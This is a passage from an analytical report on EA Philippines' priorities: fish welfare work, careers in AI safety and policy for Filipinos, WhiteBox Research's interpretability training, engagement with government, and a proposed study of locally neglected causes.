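- a webinar for government stakeholders, which cost $1,390 and had 250 attendees

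The evaluators calculated that the webinar drew attendees at a rate of about 18,000 per $100,000, and they combined such rates with a general rating for each type of work. A high rate means a webinar is a cheap way to reach officials, but the evaluators would have needed to find out what the officials did afterwards to know whether it helped fish.

By the time the review came out in 2022, Fish Welfare Initiative had paused the programme. It was short of staff and gave priority to India and China. It expected to restart in 2023 with a new managing director and to raise spending from $25,000 in 2022 to $125,000 in 2024. But in its review of 2023, it reported work in India and China and none in the Philippines, and by 2025 Animal Charity Evaluators described its work as being in India. Makaisda appears to have ended without any measured improvement in the lives of Philippine fish. Chiang now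 studies salmon welfare, according to Welfare Footprint Institute's *Chiawen Chiang*.

The pause supports AEP's view that Philippine animal work was short of staff. It also shows that AEP's first year of community building had not solved the problem, even for an organisation close to AEP.

Animal Kingdom Foundation, another of the four organisations Geronimo counted, partnered with the government's National Fisheries Research and Development Institute (NFRDI) to promote fish welfare among farmers, as reported in Philstar's *Animal Kingdom partners NFRDI promote FishKwela* (2024). At a webinar that NFRDI (2025) held for its anniversary, the foundation's campaign officer presented fish as sentient and named overstocking and poor water among the industry's problems. The cause is therefore somewhat less neglected than when AEP started, and a new fish charity would have to add to what the foundation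 already does.

### A charity for milkfish

In its 2023 review, EA Philippines also listed as an opportunity Charity Entrepreneurship's suggestion that someone start a milkfish welfare charity in the Philippines. EA Philippines hoped to explore the idea with AEP and Fish Welfare Initiative.

Two years later, Koen van Pelt and Ameer Virani founded a charity that may do this work. It started in April 2025 with a seed grant of $113,000, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Scale Welfare*. It planned to test two ideas: working with Philippine farmers to improve milkfish welfare, and persuading companies to improve the welfare of pangasius, a catfish that Vietnam exports. Charity Entrepreneurship does not say whether the Philippine idea came from the earlier proposal, but the two match closely, and Chiang sits on the new charity's advisory board. If the Vietnamese idea does better in the tests,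 the Philippines may still not have a milkfish charity.

Fish Welfare Initiative's work in India gives some idea of what the founders face. Farmers who join its programme agree to stock no more than 3,000 fish per acre and to keep their water within set limits, according to the charity's *Program Achievements* (2022). Staff test the water for free every two weeks and help farmers improve it. After six months of data, the charity decided that the gains in water quality were too small to justify a large expansion. In 2023 it aimed to help 1.5 million fish, estimated that it had helped 450,000, and spent about $730,000. That is about $1.60 per fish helped, although the money also paid for research and work in China, and the charity was unsure how much better off the fish were.

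Helping even a tenth of the Philippines' milkfish at $1.60 each would cost at least $130 million a year. The cost per fish should fall as a programme grows and needs less research, but it would have to fall a lot for a programme of that size to be affordable.

Milkfish farmers have their own reason to cooperate, because they lose money when fish die from lack of oxygen. But they might respond to better water by keeping more fish in each pond, which could cancel out the gain for each fish and leave more of them to die in ice slurry. A Philippine trial would need to track stocking density as well as oxygen levels and deaths.

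## Government policy, longtermism and AI risk

Health, mental health and farm animal welfare are near-term causes, meaning that work on them helps people or animals alive now or soon. Longtermists give more weight to dangers such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI. The founders of EA Philippines took these dangers seriously but doubted that many Filipinos were in a position to reduce them.

### Local jobs for local causes

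Tan preferred near-term causes because of comparative advantage, which depended largely on the jobs open to Filipinos. In the talk that Eure summarised, Tan explained that organisations in the global movement usually designed their jobs for people from rich countries, and that Filipinos might do better as remote freelancers because they could charge less.

The group's plan for the year from March 2022 followed the same logic. EA Philippines aimed to help members find work in the Philippines in farm animal welfare, health and development, and mental health. For longtermism and movement building, it aimed to help them work abroad or remotely, for example as virtual assistants.

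This was a reasonable division for a group whose members had different prospects, but it doesn't tell an individual which to choose. A student who tries for a longtermist career can expect to do

*p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

units of good, where *p* is the chance of getting such a job, *G* is the good done in it, and *F* is the good done in a local job after failing. Suppose a student could do 10 units by going straight into a local health job, or 8 after losing time on failed applications. If the longtermist job would do 20 units, trying for it is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 17%. If it would do 100 units, a chance of just over 2% is enough.

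Tan's argument is about *p*. Someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction will put *G* very high, so they could agree that Filipinos have poor prospects in the field and still advise the best-placed Filipinos to try. But *G* should include only what the student adds beyond the next-best applicant, which may be little if many strong candidates want the job.

In its 2023 review of strengths and weaknesses, EA Philippines reported that visa problems and the difficulty of studying abroad kept members from gaining the contacts and experience they needed for longtermist work. It also reported discrimination against Filipinos who applied for remote jobs. However, many Filipinos speak good English, and the country has a strong executive assistant industry. Some of these assistants already work for organisations in or near the effective altruism movement.

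When a reader of the group's 2022 report suggested assistant work as a recommended career, Red Bermejo, the group's former associate director, replied that people with little work experience rarely make useful assistants. That was a serious limitation for EA Philippines, which estimated that 65% of its active members were university students. Rochelle Bata did find such work, spending a year as a remote, part-time assistant to the head of Eon V Labs, a foreign longtermist organisation. She also reached the final stage of applications to Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours before co-founding Phlourish, a charity for Filipino adolescents.

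The plan also overlooked longtermist work that Filipinos could do at home. Two years earlier, Tan had suggested that a Filipino could become a biosecurity expert and push for better disease surveillance and standards in the Philippines. He thought local contacts would be an advantage.

### Early advice on AI safety

In April 2020 Tan drafted an article on whether Filipinos could help with AI safety, drawing heavily on material from 80,000 Hours. He called the problem very pressing but did not recommend the career. He believed a technical researcher would need a computer science PhD from a top foreign university, and he had not heard of any Filipino who had one.

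By October Tan had found three Filipinos on LinkedIn who had taken or were taking such PhDs. In *Feedback request on EA Philippines career advice research* (2020), he concluded that a select few could enter the field and asked for comments on a more positive draft. The three profiles showed that the path was possible, but not how many Filipinos had tried and failed. Tan had also not yet interviewed anyone who worked in AI.

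One commenter, Ryan Carey, thought people could contribute from outside the main countries but would usually need collaborators or a professorship. He doubted that AI policy in the Philippines mattered much, because so little AI research took place there. He also pointed out that only about 1% of the people outside the English-speaking countries and the EU lived in the Philippines, so it might be better to write for that whole group. Tan said he would consider a version for people in low- and middle-income countries.

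Carey's most distinctive suggestion was that Filipinos could help keep the peace between the United States and China. Diplomats might improve trade, aid and treaties, which could reduce tensions between China and South-East Asia. That could lower the chance of a US–China war, then the risk of a technological arms race, and finally the risk of human extinction. The Philippines is in an unusual position because of its dispute with China over the South China Sea. But the effect weakens at each step, and if each of the four steps passed on a tenth of it, one ten-thousandth would remain. The work might still be worthwhile if the stakes were high enough. However, Carey said the subject was outside his expertise, and Tan was unsure what a Filipino would do in practice.

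Two student interns continued the AI research under Tan's supervision and finished two reports in August 2021. One was a guide to why and how Filipinos could get a computer science PhD abroad. The other presented the views of five Filipinos in computer science on questions related to AI safety. When Tan reviewed the work in 2022, the group had not published either report or a third one on becoming a clinical psychologist in the Philippines. He wrote that the three might not have been a good use of his time, although he had learned from them not to spend much time supervising such research the following year.

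His doubts were justified for the unpublished reports, but part of the problem was that they weren't published. Most of the work was in the research and supervision, and posting the finished guides would have taken little more. The PhD guide was also useful to very few people. Finding out whether Filipinos could enter the field without a PhD, which Tan had asked about in 2020, would have helped more people.

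Members then began to organise their own study. In July 2022 Neil Limbaga and Kriz Tahimic, both computer science students, started weekly calls on a machine learning safety course from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. In 2023 the group ran an AI safety reading group. Ten of the 13 participants finished it and rated it 5 out of 5. One member, Rommel Songco, joined an international AI safety research programme that year and worked on policy proposals with Koen Holtman, who helps draft technical standards for the European Union's AI Act. Songco, a Filipino, contributed to foreign AI policy without first getting a PhD in the subject abroad.

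### The 2023 review

By April 2023, EA Philippines counted two professionals working on AI safety and at least ten students who discussed it in depth. Its review of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats included a much longer list of longtermist ideas than its 2022 plan:

- **AI:** study the state of AI in the Philippines and the opportunities there, raise AI safety on panels with government and industry, and find leaders for a local AI safety and policy group within one to two years.
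- **Biosecurity:** study local opportunities and encourage members to take courses. The organisers noted that the country already had a biorisk association and a research organisation, EpiMetrics, that worked on pandemic preparedness.
- **Catastrophic risk:** start a Philippine counterpart to Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Latin American organisation that works on global catastrophic risks. Max Stauffer of the Simon Institute, which works on international governance, had recommended this.

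The organisers also noted that biosecurity was not a priority for the government's science department. This makes the cause more neglected, so a first specialist might achieve a lot, but the cause may also be less tractable if officials are unwilling to listen or pay. A short study could have started by asking officials whether they would do either.

EA Philippines did not rank the ideas or estimate what any of them would achieve. The same list also proposed a thorough study of Filipinos' comparative advantage, which the group still lacked. However, the group chose to work on student groups, members' careers and community events during the six months of its grant. The organisers later wrote that they would consider doing more research if funding were more certain, but their funder did not renew the grant.

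### WhiteBox Research

Some members worked on AI safety without waiting for a study. Tan, Tahimic and Clark Urzo, an independent AI safety researcher, founded WhiteBox Research in August 2023 to train people in Manila in mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this field examine the calculations inside an AI model to try to work out how it produces its answers.

WhiteBox Research's funding proposal, *1.9 FTE for 9 months to pilot a training program in Manila* (2023), presented Manila as a good place for the work because a furnished one-bedroom flat cost $250–400 a month, people spoke English, and foreigners could get visas easily. By contrast, visas had been an obstacle for Filipinos who wanted to go abroad.

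WhiteBox raised $12,420 on Manifund, nearly all of it from Renan Araujo, who distributed grants through the site. Araujo knew of no other group trying to fill this gap in South-East Asia, but worried about the founders' inexperience and the difficulty of finding good mentors. The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism grant-maker, added $61,460 in November 2023.

For the first five-month course in 2024, WhiteBox accepted 13 of 53 applicants, with an average age of 21. Ten of them went on to the research phase, according to WhiteBox Research. That is good retention for a demanding part-time course, but the founders had a harder goal, which was for at least one participant to win a place by the end of 2024 in a full-time AI safety research fellowship that the participant would not otherwise have got. The first two sources of funding, about $74,000, were meant to last until roughly the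 end of the course. If exactly one participant met the goal, that place would have cost about the whole amount, so the programme's value depends heavily on how many met it and what they did next. In September 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund approved another $93,200, mainly for a second course, as Tan reported.

Tan's part in WhiteBox shows a change of view. In April 2020 he had advised Filipinos against technical AI safety careers, and in 2023 he wanted to leave his job at the Centre for Effective Altruism to work on AI safety. But he still relied on comparative advantage. The founders argued for Manila by pointing to its local advantages, and Tan took charge of marketing, operations and project management, which suited his experience better than technical research did. He seems to have changed his mind mainly about how much people could do from Manila.

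WhiteBox solves only part of the access problem. Beginners can train in the Philippines, but those who go on to full-time fellowships in London or California will still need visas.

### AI policy in the Philippines

Filipinos have also started to work on AI policy at home. AI Safety Diliman, at the University of the Philippines, trains people early in their careers for AI safety research or governance. Its president, Lexley Villasis, helped give EA Philippines' introductory talk on AI safety in July 2023. Danielle Castillo, who spoke at the group's *Intro to AI Safety Talk*, had joined lobbying efforts on AI governance in the Philippine Congress.

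In May 2026 the organisation announced an event for the first group in its AI governance programme, whose projects covered public discourse, labour and law. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026) reported that the organisers wanted rules suited to Philippine conditions instead of copies of foreign models.

This weakens Carey's objection but does not remove it. Philippine officials have little control over how American and Chinese companies build the most advanced systems, but they do have a say in how local employers, schools and government agencies use AI. Knowing local law and politics helps with policy work on those uses. Much of that work concerns near-term harms, so an argument for local AI policy is not necessarily an argument for longtermism. An organisation that wanted to reduce extinction risk would still have to explain how a Philippine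 law could affect that risk.

### Working with government

In a 2020 talk at the movement's international conference, Quijano drew on a decade of working in and with the Philippine government to explain how outsiders could win reforms or improve social services. EA Global's *Engaging effectively with governments* (2020), a short summary of the talk, presents such work as potentially very high-impact but gives no estimate of its effects.

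Public budgets are large enough that small improvements in how they are spent can matter. By 2022 Quijano managed a $16 million policy development programme at the Australian Embassy in Manila. If a manager could make a programme of that size 5% more effective, the gain would be worth $800,000 of its spending, about nine times EA Philippines' main grant for that year. But the manager can take credit for that gain only if another manager would not have made the same improvement, and the gain is small if the programme does little good.

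Members were interested in this kind of work. In a 2022 course for professionals, participants chose the week on institutional decision-making (how governments and other organisations can make better decisions) as one of their two favourites. That November, 24 people attended an online event on improving institutions. A discussion group on the subject followed in 2023, and 11 of its 18 participants finished it.

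Joseph Cubar, another co-founder of Phlourish, joined and helped run the discussion group. He was already advising the Department of Health on its statistics and was about to lead a Philippine pilot for Healthy Futures Global, a health charity that Charity Entrepreneurship had helped launch. According to EA Philippines, the charity was partnering with the department on maternal health by 2025. Cubar had worked with government agencies before the discussion group, so the group probably did not lead him to this career, but his experience shows that members could find useful openings in government.

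EA Philippines listed bureaucracy and corruption as weaknesses in 2023, citing the country's score of 33 out of 100 on the Corruption Perceptions Index. The index measures perceptions of public-sector corruption among experts and businesspeople, with 100 meaning very clean. A low score is a reason to expect reform to be difficult, but also to think the problem is large. The score is a national average, and conditions may be much better in some agencies than in others. Sam Ackary, the group's former co-director, now works on tobacco control at the Ateneo School of Government and reports that her research informed policy within two years.

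### Looking for causes that the global list misses

EA Philippines' summary of the year to March 2025 describes courses, community events and a small library, but no local research on causes. The group had one full-time post all year and about a third of another for the last four months. It highlighted members' organisations in AI safety, animal welfare, public health and mental health. By then it was leaving members to choose between near-term and long-term impact, and its *January 2025 newsletter* (2025) advertised a course in which they would ask which to focus on.

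Effective Altruism Philippines held a one-day summit in Makati in September 2025. The announcement, *EA Summit* (2025), gave global health, education, AI governance, climate and policy as examples of what attendees might already be working on. It omitted farm animals and mental health, but a short list of examples is weak evidence that the organisers had changed their focus causes.

In 2026, Ackary proposed a new study, independently of EA Philippines, to test her objection to starting from global lists. She suspected that Filipinos who cared about areas such as governance and education lacked the support to act on them. In her Manifund proposal, she wrote that a good cause must have high potential impact by rigorous standards and that people in the Philippines must be able to work on it. The second condition resembles Tan's comparative advantage, but his ranking had left out the first.

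There is outside evidence that both areas matter. In *Constraints Analysis Philippines 2024* (2024), the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government aid agency, names poor local governance as one of the main constraints on the country's economic growth. In *Providing evidence-based recommendations to improve Philippine education* (2024), the research organisation IDinsight describes a severe learning crisis among Filipino children.

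This supports Ackary on scale, but neglectedness is less clear. IDinsight was already advising a congressional commission on education, and the American agency did its analysis to prepare an aid programme. The movement's list also includes some governance work, since EA Philippines had taught institutional decision-making in 2022 and 2023. The best opportunities may therefore be narrower than "education" or "governance", such as a particular reform that no organisation is working on.

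Ackary planned to interview 8 to 12 people, including members of EA Philippines, people outside the movement and leaders in the development sector. She would then write a profile of one cause and a short report on whether a larger study was worthwhile. The budget was $940, including $690 for about 46 hours of her time.

She acknowledged that the interviews might stay superficial, that the findings might be inconclusive, and that too many interviewees might share the movement's assumptions. To reduce bias, she would ask everyone the same questions and have at least two independent advisers review the findings. But her wider advisory group was to be about ten founders from EA Philippines, who might well share those assumptions. The interviews were also meant to focus on what global frameworks miss, which invites interviewees to agree that the frameworks miss something. A fairer test would be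 to ask interviewees for their best opportunities first, then check which ones the global lists omit. Even then, a dozen interviews could suggest causes but not show that any of them is better than vitamin A supplements or work on fish farms.

Kyle Lucchese, a supporter of the group, gave $938 in about March 2026, according to his donation record. Ackary had posted no findings on Manifund by June, but this may only be because her schedule was too short. She had allowed six to eight weeks at two to four hours a week, or 32 hours at most. At that pace, 46 hours of work would take 12 to 23 weeks.
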